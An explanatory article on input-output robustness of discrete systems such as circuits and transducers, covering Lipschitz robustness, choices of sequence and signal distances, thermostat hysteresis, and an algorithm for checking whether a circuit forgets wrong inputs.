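# Input-output robustness of discrete systems: verifying that small input changes yield small output changes

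## What is input-output robustness, and why do discrete systems need their own definition?

Input-output robustness means that a small change in a system's input causes only a small change in its output. Control engineers have studied it for more than fifty years, as Rungger and Tabuada (2013) note in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, mostly for systems whose quantities vary smoothly, such as speeds and temperatures. A discrete system has inputs, outputs and internal states that take values from finite or countable sets and change in steps. Examples include digital circuits, computer programs and neural networks that run with finitely many bits. Changing a single bit can alter everything such a system does afterwards, and the ordinary definition of continuity does not rule this out. Henzinger (2008), in *Two challenges in embedded systems design*, suggested treating robustness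 as a form of continuity, but it is difficult to find a definition that some discrete systems satisfy and others fail.

Input-output robustness matters most for embedded controllers, the computers inside aircraft, cars and industrial plant that read sensors and issue commands. Engineers usually verify such a controller by showing that it gives the right output for every input their model of the environment allows. But real inputs stray outside that model because sensors are inaccurate and communication links delay or corrupt messages. Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, therefore argue that a system should not only function correctly but also degrade smoothly as its input gets worse. Their examples also include text processors that receive misspelt keywords and biological software that receives DNA strings with sequencing errors.

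On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet pitched nose-down twice without any command from the crew, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), three separate units supplied the flight computers with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The computers normally averaged the first two values. If either of these differed clearly from the other two readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This method worked well against a single false spike, but it failed when one unit sent several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers pitched the aircraft down.

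The flight computers ran as programmed, but the program turned a few brief errors in one of three channels into a violent manoeuvre. The ATSB knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed the flaw, which is a good reason to want a proof that covers every input.

Such a proof needs a way to measure change. *A theory of robust software synthesis* (2011) points out that a verifier that can only classify behaviour as right or wrong cannot distinguish a catastrophic failure from a small deviation. The paper also shows that standard methods for automatically constructing a correct controller can produce one that a bounded disturbance can drive into any state.

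### Sequences and the machines that process them

A discrete system runs in ticks. At each tick, it reads one symbol from a finite set called its input alphabet. An eight-bit temperature sensor, for example, has an alphabet of 256 symbols. The symbols the system reads over time form an input sequence, and its responses form an output sequence. Tarraf, Megretski and Dahleh (2011) call such systems "systems over finite alphabets" in *Input/Output Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets*.

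A transducer is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of input symbols and writes a sequence of output symbols. A Mealy machine is a deterministic transducer that writes exactly one output symbol for each input symbol. A designer specifies one by listing its states, choosing a starting state and giving two rules, which determine the next state and the output symbol from the current state and input symbol. The state is the machine's only memory, so earlier inputs can affect the current output only through the current state. In hardware, delay elements store the state. Each holds one bit for one clock tick, so a circuit with *k* of them has at most 2^*k* states.

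A disturbance is an input, or a change to an input, that the designer did not intend. Rungger and Tabuada trace disturbances, including noise and faulty communication channels, to assumptions that hold at design time but fail at run time. Nominal behaviour is what the system does when no disturbance occurs. Tabuada's *Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems* reserves the symbol ⊥ for "no disturbance" and defines the nominal environment as the one that sends ⊥ at every tick.

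The simplest measure of change is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. The sequences 10110 and 11100 differ at the second and fourth positions, so their distance is 2. For infinite sequences, the distance is the limit of the distances between longer and longer prefixes, and it may be infinite. Other distances suit sequences that gain or lose symbols, or systems in which when errors occur matters more than how many there are.

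### Why uniform continuity excludes nothing

For continuous systems the usual formal requirement is uniform continuity. Write *f* for the system, *s* and *t* for two inputs, and *d* for distance. The system is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

*d*(*s*, *t*) < δ implies *d*(*f*(*s*), *f*(*t*)) < ε.

For any bound on the output change, however small, some limit δ on the input change keeps the output change within that bound. The same δ must work for every input.

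Uniform continuity places no constraint on a deterministic discrete system under Hamming distance, because distances are whole numbers and no change is smaller than one symbol. For any ε > 0, choose δ = 1/2. Two inputs less than 1/2 apart must be at distance 0, so they are the same sequence. A deterministic system gives the same output for both, so the output distance is 0, which is less than ε. This argument assumes only that the system is deterministic, so it applies even to very erratic circuits. *Robustness of Sequential Circuits*, by Doyen, Henzinger and colleagues, concludes that every discrete system is uniformly continuous under such distances.

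Even where continuity is a meaningful condition, it can be too weak to guarantee robustness. *Proving Programs Robust* gives the example of the exponential function e^*x*, which is continuous, but the effect of a small finite change in *x* grows without bound as *x* increases. Raising *x* by 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the result at *x* = 0 and more than 2,300 at *x* = 10.

What is missing in both cases is a rate. Lipschitz continuity supplies one:

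*d*(*f*(*s*), *f*(*t*)) ≤ *K* · *d*(*s*, *t*) for all inputs *s* and *t* a finite distance apart.

Henzinger and colleagues call a transducer *K*-robust, for a given constant *K*, if its output changes by at most *K* times the change in its input. Changing one input symbol, the smallest possible change, may therefore alter at most *K* output symbols, a limit that some systems exceed.

For a Mealy machine that accepts every input sequence, checking changes of one symbol is enough under the Hamming distance. If changing one input symbol alters at most *K* output symbols, then changing *m* input symbols alters at most *K* · *m*, because the changes can be made one at a time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a similar idea for language models, where the counterpart of the Lipschitz constant *K* is the largest shift in the model's output distribution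 under the smallest admissible change to the text, such as a single edit.

For the guarantee to be useful, the same constant *K* must also work for sequences of every length. If inputs had a fixed length *n*, any Mealy machine would be K-robust with *K* = *n*, because at most *n* output symbols can change.

The Lipschitz form remains in use. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) extends it from raw data to properties of data. One of the paper's examples is a malware detector that counts suspicious patterns in a file. Changing a few bytes should change its verdict only a little, and reordering the bytes should not change it at all.

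### The latch and the two-step delay

Two small machines from the work of Doyen and colleagues show the difference that the Lipschitz condition detects. Both read and write single bits.

The latch outputs 0 until it reads a 1, and from then on it outputs 1. Its output at any tick is the logical OR of all inputs so far. It needs two states, "no 1 yet" and "1 seen", and a feedback loop that carries the stored bit from each tick to the next. Designers build latches deliberately, for example in alarms that must sound until somebody resets them.

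The two-step delay repeats its input two ticks later. It has four states, one for each possible value of the last two input bits. If it starts with two zeros in memory, its first two outputs are 0.

| System | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Latch | 00000000 | 00000000 |
| Latch | 00100000 | 00111111 |
| Two-step delay | 00000000 | 00000000 |
| Two-step delay | 00100000 | 00001000 |

In both pairs, the inputs differ only at the third position. The latch's outputs differ at six positions, the third and all later ones. On a sequence of 800 bits, the same change would alter 798 outputs. For any *K*, flipping the first bit of an input of *K* + 1 zeros changes *K* + 1 outputs, so the latch is not *K*-robust for any *K*. The delay copies each input bit to one output position, or to none if the sequence ends first, so it is 1-robust.

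Henzinger and colleagues make the same contrast with two transducers. They feed each one a run of *k* + 1 copies of the letter *a*, then the same run with its first letter changed to *b*. This changes all *k* + 1 output letters in one machine but only one in the other.

A machine's robustness depends on whether an old input can affect its output indefinitely. Memory alone does not make a machine fragile, since the delay has memory as well as the latch. K-robustness must hold for all pairs of inputs, so a single pair that violates it shows that a machine is not K-robust. Testing can miss such a pair. The latch outputs 01111111 for both 01000000 and 01100000, so the changed bit has no effect, and a tester who tried only inputs that begin with a 1 would find no weakness.

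### Control inputs and disturbances

Designers sometimes want a large change in the output. For example, a pilot who selects a different flight mode expects the aircraft to behave differently from then on. A definition of robustness that treated all inputs the same way would classify any machine with a mode switch as not robust.

Doyen and colleagues borrow a remedy from control theory and divide the inputs into two groups. Control inputs are meant to change what the system does. Disturbance inputs may carry correct data, but the environment can also introduce errors into them. The robustness test compares two input sequences only if their control parts are identical.

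They illustrate the division with a half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits, *d*1 and *d*2, and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. For inputs 1 and 0, the sum is 1 and the carry is 0; for 1 and 1, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1. The half-adder has no memory, so a wrong value of *d*1 at one tick can make the outputs wrong only at that tick.

The example then adds a small controller to the half-adder, with its own input, *ctr*. Both outputs stay at 0 until *ctr* first becomes 1, when the controller switches the half-adder on permanently. If *d*1 is held at 1 and *d*2 at 0, the sum bit is 0 forever when *ctr* is 0000… and 1 forever when *ctr* is 1000…. Changing one symbol of *ctr* changes the sum bit at every tick, because the controller is a latch in front of the adder. When *ctr* is classed as a control input, however, the test never compares these two runs. It compares runs that differ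 in *d*1 and *d*2, and the controlled half-adder passes because each wrong symbol in those inputs still affects only its own tick.

The designer chooses which inputs count as controls and which as disturbances. The same latch fails the robustness test if its input is labelled a disturbance and passes if it is labelled a control. Labelling every input a control would make any deterministic system provably robust, because the test would then compare each input sequence only with itself. The label assumes that control signals arrive intact, which has to be ensured separately. Doyen and colleagues suggest using error-correcting codes or sending the input several times.

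They also use a second circuit to show what happens when the assumption fails. This circuit adds or subtracts four-bit numbers and switches between the two operations each time a signal goes high. The signals 1100… and 1000… differ in only one place, but the first returns the circuit to adding permanently, while the second leaves it subtracting forever. If noise can reach that signal, the signal has to count as a disturbance, and the circuit is not robust. This can be fixed by changing the encoding so that the signal specifies the operation at every tick, because a corrupted symbol then spoils only one result.

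### Correctness and fault tolerance are separate properties

Robustness in the Lipschitz sense compares a system's outputs with one another and does not measure whether they are correct. For example, a machine that outputs 0 for every input is *K*-robust for every positive *K*, though it is useless for almost any purpose.

A correct system can also be fragile. If the specification is "report whether a 1 has ever occurred", the latch is correct, and every other correct machine computes the same function and is just as fragile. Changing the implementation therefore cannot help. The designer has to change the specification, for instance by requiring three consecutive 1s before the alarm sounds, which at least stops a single false 1 among zeros from setting it off. *Specification-Centered Robustness*, by Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, treats robustness as a requirement beyond correctness and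 uses the specification to measure it. Under one of its two definitions, a system is robust if finitely many incorrect inputs cannot cause infinitely many incorrect outputs.

Fault tolerance is the ability to keep delivering the specified service when a component fails. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues list it as one way to make a system dependable, alongside preventing, removing and forecasting faults. Input-output robustness concerns how much the output changes when the input changes, assuming the system computes its function correctly. The A330 was designed to tolerate faults, with three sensor units and a rule for comparing them. But that rule was itself a discrete system with a memory of 1.2 seconds, and it responded badly to a particular pattern of wrong inputs.

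The JetBlue Airbus A320 that pitched down on 30 October 2025 appears to have had a different problem. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and called for precautionary changes across the fleet. The Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, in *Single Event Upset*, considers a cosmic ray more plausible because no solar proton event was in progress that day. Under either explanation, a particle flipped a bit inside a flight computer. A proof about how the program responds to its sensors would not have covered this, because the computer was briefly not running the program as written.

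A robustness proof can still cover such faults if the analyst models them as inputs. Rungger and Tabuada count hardware and software errors among the discrete disturbances, so a flipped bit can enter the model as a disturbance input that rewrites the state. The two small machines then behave much as before. If the latch's stored bit flips from 0 to 1, its output stays at 1 from then on. In the two-step delay, a flipped bit leaves the memory within two ticks.

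## How should the size of a change be measured, and which jumps are wanted?

Whether a system is *K*-robust depends on two distances, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. The same circuit can be robust under one choice of distances but not another, so the designer has to choose them before trying to prove robustness. The designer also has to decide where a large change in the output is acceptable, because a system that turns a temperature into "on" or "off" must switch between them at some temperature.

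*Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) sets out three criteria for a useful distance. It should be quick to compute, and signals that are close should satisfy nearly the same requirements. Systems that engineers consider alike should also be close under it.

### Distances between sequences

Hamming distance gives every wrong symbol the same weight. This suits a link that flips single bits, but not a thermometer, where an error of one degree usually matters less than an error of fifty. Samanta, Deshmukh and Chaudhuri, in *Robustness Analysis of String Transducers*, therefore attach a penalty diff(*a*, *b*) to each pair of symbols. Their weighted Manhattan distance adds up the penalties position by position:

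*d*(*s*, *t*) = diff(*s*₁, *t*₁) + diff(*s*₂, *t*₂) + …

If every mismatch has a penalty of 1, the total penalty equals the Hamming distance for sequences of the same length. The penalties must obey the triangle inequality, so the penalty for replacing *a* with *c* directly may not exceed the combined penalties for replacing *a* with *b* and then *b* with *c*.

Comparing sequences position by position is misleading when a link loses or duplicates a message, because every later symbol shifts. Aiswarya, Manuel and Sunny (2024), in *Edit Distance of Finite State Transducers*, compare 0101…01 with 1010…10. These differ at every position, so their Hamming distance grows with their length. But deleting the first 0 and adding a 0 at the end turns the first into the second, so their edit distance, the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed, is never more than 2. *Edit Distance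 of Finite-Valued Transducers* (2026) recommends edit distance for machines that write text, such as spell checkers.

Edit distance can also carry weights. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* symbols of *s* and the first *j* symbols of *t*, and let α be the price of inserting or deleting a symbol. Then *D*(*i*, *j*) is the smallest of

- *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + diff(*s*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ), which keeps or replaces the last symbol;
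- *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + α, which deletes it;
- *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + α, which inserts one.

The calculation starts from *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*α and *D*(0, *j*) = *j*α and fills in a table row by row. Samanta and colleagues use the strings accca and caca, with a penalty of α = 1 for each insertion or deletion and 2 for exchanging *a* and *c*. Deleting the first *a* adds 1 and changing the second *c* to *a* adds 2, so the weighted distance is 3. It would be 2 if every operation had a penalty of 1.

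Some versions of edit distance leave out substitutions or allow swaps of neighbouring letters. Aiswarya and colleagues show that both stay within a factor of two of the ordinary version, so switching to either can at most double *K*. Switching from Hamming distance to edit distance can have a far larger effect. Doyen and colleagues describe a sample-and-hold circuit that reads its input at every odd tick and outputs each value twice. Replacing one input symbol changes at most two outputs, so the circuit is 2-robust under Hamming distance. On the input 01010101, it samples only the 0s and outputs 00000000. If an extra 0 is inserted at the front, the circuit samples 1s from the third tick onwards and outputs 1 for as long as the pattern continues. A single insertion can therefore change any number of outputs, so no *K* works under edit distance.

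The circuit fails because it counts ticks, and an inserted symbol shifts the whole input relative to that count. This failure is irrelevant for clocked hardware that never gains or loses a symbol. Doyen and colleagues suggest edit-like distances for circuits designed to tolerate irregular delays.

### When an error surfaces

Hamming distance and edit distance both count errors without regard to when they occur. Doyen and colleagues show why this can matter with a small circuit that outputs 1 until it first reads a 0. At that tick it outputs 0 if an odd number of 1s came before, and 1 if even. After that it always outputs 1.

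| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 11111110 | 11111110 |
| 01111110 | 11111111 |

The inputs differ only at the first tick, and the outputs differ only at the eighth. No output of this circuit contains more than one 0, so any two outputs differ in at most two places, and the circuit is 2-robust under Hamming distance for inputs of any length. But with a million 1s in the middle instead of six, the wrong output would appear at tick 1,000,002. At a thousand ticks per second, that is almost 17 minutes after the error, long after an operator might have concluded that the circuit had recovered.

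Doyen and colleagues exclude such circuits by using the common suffix distance, the last position at which two sequences differ. In the example it is 1 for the inputs and 8 for the outputs. Their definition of robustness requires a fixed number *b* such that, if the inputs stop differing before tick *k*, the outputs stop differing before tick *k* + *b*. The delayed circuit has no such *b*. They add *b* instead of multiplying by a constant so that the permitted recovery time does not depend on when the error occurs. The common suffix distance is the same however many errors come before the last one, so a single wrong symbol at tick 8 counts as much as eight wrong symbols in a row from tick 1.

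The Cantor distance instead depends on where two sequences first differ. If they first differ at position *n*, their distance is 2⁻ⁿ, so a fault that begins late in a run counts as small. Doyen and colleagues call the common suffix distance the inverse of the Cantor distance. That description fits sequences that differ in one place, because moving the error later raises the common suffix distance and lowers the Cantor distance.

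The Cantor distance is no use for testing the robustness of Mealy machines, because every Mealy machine is 1-robust under it. The machine's output at any tick depends only on inputs up to that tick, so two outputs cannot differ before their inputs do. Even the latch is 1-robust, although a single wrong input bit can corrupt its output forever.

The distances can give very different values for the same pair of sequences. Suppose a sensor sends the readings 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 4, 4 and the link drops the 5. The receiver then gets 2, 3, 6, 4, 4, 4 in its first six ticks instead of 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 4.

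| Distance | Error it suits | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | flipped bits | 3 |
| Weighted Manhattan, penalty = size of the gap | inaccurate readings | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 |
| Edit | lost or duplicated messages | 2 |
| Common suffix | errors whose effects must end by a deadline | 4 |
| Cantor | faults that begin at an unknown time | 2⁻² = 1/4 |

One reading disappeared and another entered at the end to fill the gap, and only the edit distance reflects this. If the readings had kept varying for a thousand ticks, the first, second and fourth values in the table could have grown into the hundreds or thousands while the edit distance stayed at 2. Another approach assigns a weight to each disturbance without comparing two input sequences.

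The choice also affects whether an algorithm can do the checking. In *Hamming distance between finite transducers*, Dartois, Héam and colleagues (2026) study whether two machines that read the same input always give outputs within a bounded Hamming distance, which an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. They note that Lipschitz robustness, which compares outputs for different inputs, is undecidable for transducers in general, so checking it requires restricted classes of machine.

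### Distances between timed signals

Events in a physical system can also happen between ticks. Suppose one signal switches from 0 to 1 at 3 seconds and another at 3.1 seconds. They differ by 1 for a tenth of a second, so their greatest difference at any moment is as large as it can be. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that comparing signals moment by moment exaggerates the gap between models that use different numerical methods or contain components with slightly irregular timing.

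They use the Skorokhod distance, which allows one signal's timeline to stretch and shrink. A retiming *r* is a continuous, strictly increasing function that matches each moment *t* in one signal with a moment *r*(*t*) in the other. The distance between signals *x* and *y* is the least value, over all retimings, of the larger of two quantities:

- the greatest time shift, |*r*(*t*) − *t*|;
- the greatest remaining difference in value between *x*(*r*(*t*)) and *y*(*t*).

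For the two switches, a retiming that matches 3 seconds with 3.1 seconds removes the difference in value, so the distance is 0.1. Because the definition compares seconds with volts or degrees, the designer has to decide how much delay is equivalent to one unit of error in value.

*Lipschitz Robustness of Timed I/O Systems* (Henzinger, Otop and Samanta, 2015) defines two more distances. The timed Manhattan distance is the integral over time of the difference between the two signals' values. The accumulated delay distance is the sum of the delays between matching events, and is infinite if the two signals do not contain the same events in the same order. The table applies all three distances to signals that take the values 0 and 1 and have well-separated events.

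| Change to the signal | Timed Manhattan | Accumulated delay | Skorokhod |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch comes 0.1 s late | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten switches each come 0.1 s late | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A false pulse lasts 0.1 s | 0.1 | infinite | 1 |

The Skorokhod distance suits a channel that delivers everything slightly late, and the accumulated delay distance suits one where delays add up. The timed Manhattan distance suits short electrical glitches, since it treats a brief pulse as a small change. Henzinger and colleagues give a circuit that turns such a glitch into a lasting error. Its output is 1 whenever its input is 1 or its own output was 1 one time unit earlier. With a time unit of one second, a 0.1-second pulse repeats every second forever, causing 6 seconds of wrong output in the first minute. Without the feedback loop, the pulse appears only twice.

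There is good evidence that the Skorokhod distance meets the requirement that close signals satisfy similar specifications. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) proves that, for signals whose values change at a rate of at most *L*, the margin by which a signal meets a specification changes by at most (1 + *L*) times the Skorokhod distance. In tests by Deshmukh and colleagues, two models that differed only in their numerical solver drifted far enough apart to break a requirement on how quickly the system settled.

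### Why a yes-or-no decision must jump

Suppose a thermostat must turn a heater on at 18 °C and off at 22 °C, and its sensor reports the temperature in steps of *h* degrees. Somewhere between 18 and 22, two neighbouring readings must give different outputs. If the designer measures input changes in degrees and counts a changed output as 1, then *K* must be at least 1/*h*. That is at least 10 for steps of 0.1 degrees and at least 1,000 for steps of 0.001 degrees. A finer sensor therefore raises the minimum *K*, and no finite *K* works for a continuous reading.

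Hamming distance hides this jump because it counts every changed reading as 1, however small the change. A thermostat without memory is therefore 1-robust. Separating control inputs from disturbances does not help either, because the same reading contains both the true temperature and the noise.

Physical devices have a further difficulty. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. His argument uses an old philosophical puzzle about an ass that stands between two bales of hay. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and let *A*ₜ(*x*) be the ass's position after *t* seconds if it starts at *x*. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that the position of any physical object depends continuously on where it started. A continuous function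 that runs from 0 to 1 takes every value in between, so for some range of starting points the ass has reached neither bale after *t* seconds. This holds however large *t* is, so from some starting points the ass starves before it reaches a bale.

This problem arises in computers when an external device raises a signal at an arbitrary moment. Before executing its next instruction, the processor has to determine whether the signal is present. If 0 volts means 0 and 5 volts means 1, a processor that checks too early may pass on 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits read as 0 and others as 1. Either value would be acceptable, but all the circuits have to read the same one.

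A rule such as "stop if you cannot decide" does not avoid the problem, because the device must then decide whether it can decide. Random noise does not remove the problem either. Noise makes it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but it is as likely to push a falling ball back towards the edge as a balanced one off it.

The argument shows only that slow decisions are possible, not that they are common. Lamport notes that in a well-designed circuit the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with time. If the range of undecided inputs halves every nanosecond, waiting another 30 nanoseconds makes it about a billion times smaller. Engineers therefore allow extra time for the decision, for example by letting the processor respond to a signal three instructions later.

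The argument also does not apply to inputs that already fall into two separate ranges, such as the voltages in a settled memory register. This is why the finite-state model works inside a chip. The risk is at the chip's boundary, where sensor readings and unsynchronised signals can enter at a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. A robustness proof that assumes discrete symbols as input does not cover such a voltage.

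The premise of continuity is open to question. No experiment can confirm it directly, and Lamport analyzes one device but does not prove in general that quantum measurements obey the principle.

A system can avoid the problem if it may take as long as it needs. In Lamport's example, a driver heading for a tree cannot decide which side to pass. If the driver slows down as the choice gets closer and stops when necessary, the car never hits the tree, but it may wait there for a long time.

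A system can also replace a sharp decision with a gradual response. A heater whose power falls steadily from 100% at 19 °C to 0% at 21 °C has no jump, so a change of 0.1 degrees alters its power by at most 5 percentage points. Even an output with only two values can change gradually if the time at which it switches can vary. Henzinger and colleagues compare two machines that check whether the interval between ticks exceeds a limit Δ. The first waits for the next tick and then outputs a verdict for the whole interval. If every interval grows from Δ to slightly more, its entire output changes from "within the limit" to "too long". The second outputs "within the limit" after each tick and switches to "too long" if Δ passes without another tick. The same change in the input alters its output only during the short excess at the end of each interval.

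### A thermostat with one threshold or two

If the heater can only be on or off, the designer has to decide how the thermostat should behave near the jump. The simplest design has one threshold and turns the heater on whenever the reading is below 20 °C. When the temperature stays near 20 °C, small noise makes the heater switch repeatedly. This switching, called chatter, wears out equipment.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for switching on and off. For example, the thermostat turns the heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, and leaves it as it was between these temperatures. The table compares the two designs, with the heater initially off.

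| Readings (°C) | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9, 20.1, 19.9, 20.1, 19.9, 20.1 | on, off, on, off, on, off | off, off, off, off, off, off |
| 20.5, 20.5, 20.5, 20.5, 20.5, 20.5 | off, off, off, off, off, off | off, off, off, off, off, off |
| 20.5, 20.5, 18.5, 20.5, 20.5, 20.5 | off, off, on, off, off, off | off, off, on, on, on, on |

Hysteresis stops the chatter in the first row, but it needs one bit of memory to record whether the heater is on, and a disturbance can change that bit. In the last row, a single false reading of 18.5 alters one output of the simple thermostat and four outputs of the thermostat with hysteresis. If the readings stayed at 20.5, which is between the thresholds, the bit would not change back and the heater would remain on indefinitely. Under Hamming distance, the simple design is 1-robust, while the design with hysteresis is not *K*-robust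 for any *K*.

In a real house, the heater would usually warm the room past 21 °C and the thermostat would then switch it off, so the false reading would cause one unnecessary period of heating. *K*-robustness does not account for this correction because it compares fixed input sequences, which do not respond to the output. The correction can also fail on a cold day, when a weak heater might hold the room at 20.5 °C and never bring it to the upper threshold.

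A thermostat with limited memory cannot rule out repeated switching. Suppose its output depends only on the last *M* readings and settles whenever the temperature stays constant. It must settle on "on" at 18 °C and "off" at 22 °C, so there are two neighbouring readings, one step *h* apart, at which it settles differently. If the temperature alternates between these two readings, staying at each for *M* ticks, the heater switches in every cycle, however small *h* is. A thermostat with hysteresis avoids this only because its memory has no time limit.

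A designer can still slow the switching. A thermostat that samples the temperature every ten minutes and holds its decision between samples can switch at most once every ten minutes, but one false reading can leave the heater in the wrong state for the full ten minutes.

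## When does a circuit forget a wrong input?

One false reading can leave a thermostat with two thresholds in the wrong state indefinitely, while the two-step delay outputs one wrong bit and then returns to normal. Doyen and colleagues give an exact test for distinguishing these two behaviors in any circuit built from logic gates and delay elements. They measure change by the common suffix distance.

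The test compares two input sequences with the same control part. A circuit passes if there is a fixed *b* such that, whenever the inputs agree from position *k* onward, the outputs agree from position *k* + *b* onward. An error at tick *m* can then affect the outputs from tick *m* through tick *m* + *b*, but no later ones. The smallest such *b* is 0 for a circuit without memory and 2 for the two-step delay, while no *b* works for the latch.

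### Bounded disturbance memory

Doyen and colleagues prove that a circuit passes exactly when it has what they call a finite disturbance horizon. This means that, for some fixed *b*, the only disturbance inputs that can affect the output at any tick are the current one and the *b* before it. The output may still depend on every control input since the start, and on how many ticks have passed.

One half of the proof assumes that the memory is bounded. If the disturbances in two runs last differ at tick *m*, then from tick *m* + *b* + 1 on, the last *b* + 1 disturbances are the same in both. The control inputs are the same throughout, so the outputs agree from that tick on.

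The other half assumes that the circuit passes. If two inputs have the same controls and their disturbances last differ before tick *t* − *b*, then their outputs last differ before tick *t* and are equal at *t*. Disturbances older than *b* ticks therefore have no effect on the output at *t*.

Every circuit without a feedback loop therefore passes. A signal in such a circuit goes through each delay element at most once, so *b* is at most the number of delay elements. These circuits also recover when a link loses or inserts a symbol. Once the delay elements hold the same recent symbols in both runs, the outputs match again, apart from a shift in time.

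Only a circuit with a feedback loop can fail to forget a wrong input, but many circuits with loops do forget it. The sample-and-hold circuit, for example, reads its input only at every second tick and uses a loop to track which ticks those are. No input reaches that loop, so a wrong input can't corrupt it. Each output depends only on the current input or the one before, and *b* is 1.

Doyen and colleagues also make a latch harmless by adding an AND gate and a delay element, which turns the whole circuit into a one-step delay. This works if the gate combines the latch's output with the previous input. The latch is already at 1 whenever the previous input was 1, so the gate's output always equals the previous input. The latch still stores its bit forever, but the bit no longer affects the output.

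### When two runs reach the same state

An algorithm cannot try infinitely many input sequences, so it needs a condition on states. Two copies of a Mealy machine might receive the same controls but different disturbances for a while, and then the same input. Doyen and colleagues call the machine synchronised if there is a number β such that any β common inputs bring both copies to the same state, after which they behave identically.

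They prove that a circuit has bounded disturbance memory exactly when its minimal Mealy machine is synchronised, and that the smallest β equals the smallest *b*. A machine is minimal if any two of its states give different outputs for some input sequence. The test must use the minimal machine because of circuits like the latch with the added AND gate. Two copies of this latch can store different bits forever while giving the same outputs, so a test on the unreduced machine would wrongly fail it. Minimising a machine with *n* states takes time proportional to *n* log *n*.

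Every sufficiently long common input must bring the copies to the same state, not just one particular input. Reading a 1 puts both copies of a latch in the same state, but they may never read a 1. Dijkstra's self-stabilising algorithms, which Rungger and Tabuada treat as a special case of robust systems, must also recover in finitely many steps, but their behaviour is compared with nominal behaviour instead of a second copy.

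Computer scientists studied a narrower version of this condition decades earlier. In *The Theory of Definite Automata*, Perles, Rabin and Shamir (1963) examined circuits whose action depends only on the last *k* inputs. They gave decision procedures that take about *n*³ steps for a problem of size *n*, when some algorithms for automata needed about 2^*n*. In *On Definite Automata and Related Systems*, Steinby (1969) traces the idea to the neural nets that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943, and notes that these circuits are exactly those that engineers can build without feedback loops.

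In a definite machine, any two states lead to the same state after enough identical inputs. Doyen and colleagues require this only of states that two runs can occupy at the same tick under the same controls. The sample-and-hold circuit is not definite, because its output depends on whether the tick is odd or even. But two runs that start together are always both on an odd tick or both on an even one, so the circuit meets the condition set by Doyen and colleagues.

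### Searching for a cycle

The algorithm takes a minimal Mealy machine and works in three steps.

1. Start both copies in the initial state. For each control symbol and each choice of two disturbance symbols, one for each copy, record the pair of states that the copies reach. Repeat this from every new pair until no more appear.
2. Keep only the pairs in which the two states differ. Draw an arrow from one pair to another wherever a single input symbol, given to both copies, leads from one to the other. If the symbol brings both copies to the same state, draw no arrow.
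3. Look for a cycle of arrows. If there is one, repeating its inputs keeps the copies apart for ever, and the circuit fails. If there is none, the copies must eventually merge, and the circuit passes.

A circuit with |*Q*| states has (|*Q*|² − |*Q*|)/2 pairs of different states. If the copies were still in different states after that many common inputs, they would have visited some pair twice, which would make a cycle. So if a circuit passes for some *b*, it passes for *b* = (|*Q*|² − |*Q*|)/2.

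The running time is proportional to

(|*Q*|² + |*Q*|)/2 · |Σ_C| · |Σ_D|²,

where Σ_C is the control alphabet and Σ_D the disturbance alphabet. The plus sign appears because the first step also visits pairs in which both copies are in the same state. The size of the disturbance alphabet is squared because this step tries every combination of two disturbance symbols.

The latch has two states, so it has only one pair of distinct states. The two copies reach this pair at the first tick if one reads 0 and the other reads 1. If both then read 1, they enter the same state, but if both read 0, each stays where it was, so an arrow leads from the pair back to itself. The latch therefore fails the check, and the search also finds two inputs that prove it, 0000… and 1000….

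A cycle can also run through several pairs. The circuit in the previous section that can hide an error for a million ticks has three states: "even number of 1s so far", "odd number of 1s so far" and "finished". If one copy reads a 0 at the start and the other a 1, the first is finished and the second is in the odd state. They stay in different states until both read a 0. Each 1 that both read switches the second copy between odd and even, so the search finds a cycle of two pairs.

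The two-step delay has four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, which form six pairs, all reachable within two ticks. When both states in a pair receive the same input, each drops its older bit and gains the same new bit.

| Pair of states | After a common 0 | After a common 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 00 and 10 | 01 and 11 |
| 00 and 11 | 00 and 10 | 01 and 11 |
| 01 and 10 | 10 and 00 | 11 and 01 |
| 10 and 11 | 00 and 10 | 01 and 11 |
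| 00 and 10 | merged in 00 | merged in 01 |
| 01 and 11 | merged in 10 | merged in 11 |

The arrows from the first four pairs lead to the last two, which have no outgoing arrows. There is therefore no cycle, and the delay passes. The longest path visits two pairs, so the true value of *b* is 2, compared with the general bound of (16 − 4)/2 = 6.

For implementation, the description of cycle detection in the body of the paper by Doyen and colleagues is more reliable than the pseudocode in its appendix. The pseudocode rejects a machine as soon as any pair leads to another, so it would wrongly fail the delay. A simple correct method is to delete all pairs without outgoing arrows and repeat. If some pairs can never be deleted, there is a cycle. Otherwise, the number of rounds is the smallest *b*.

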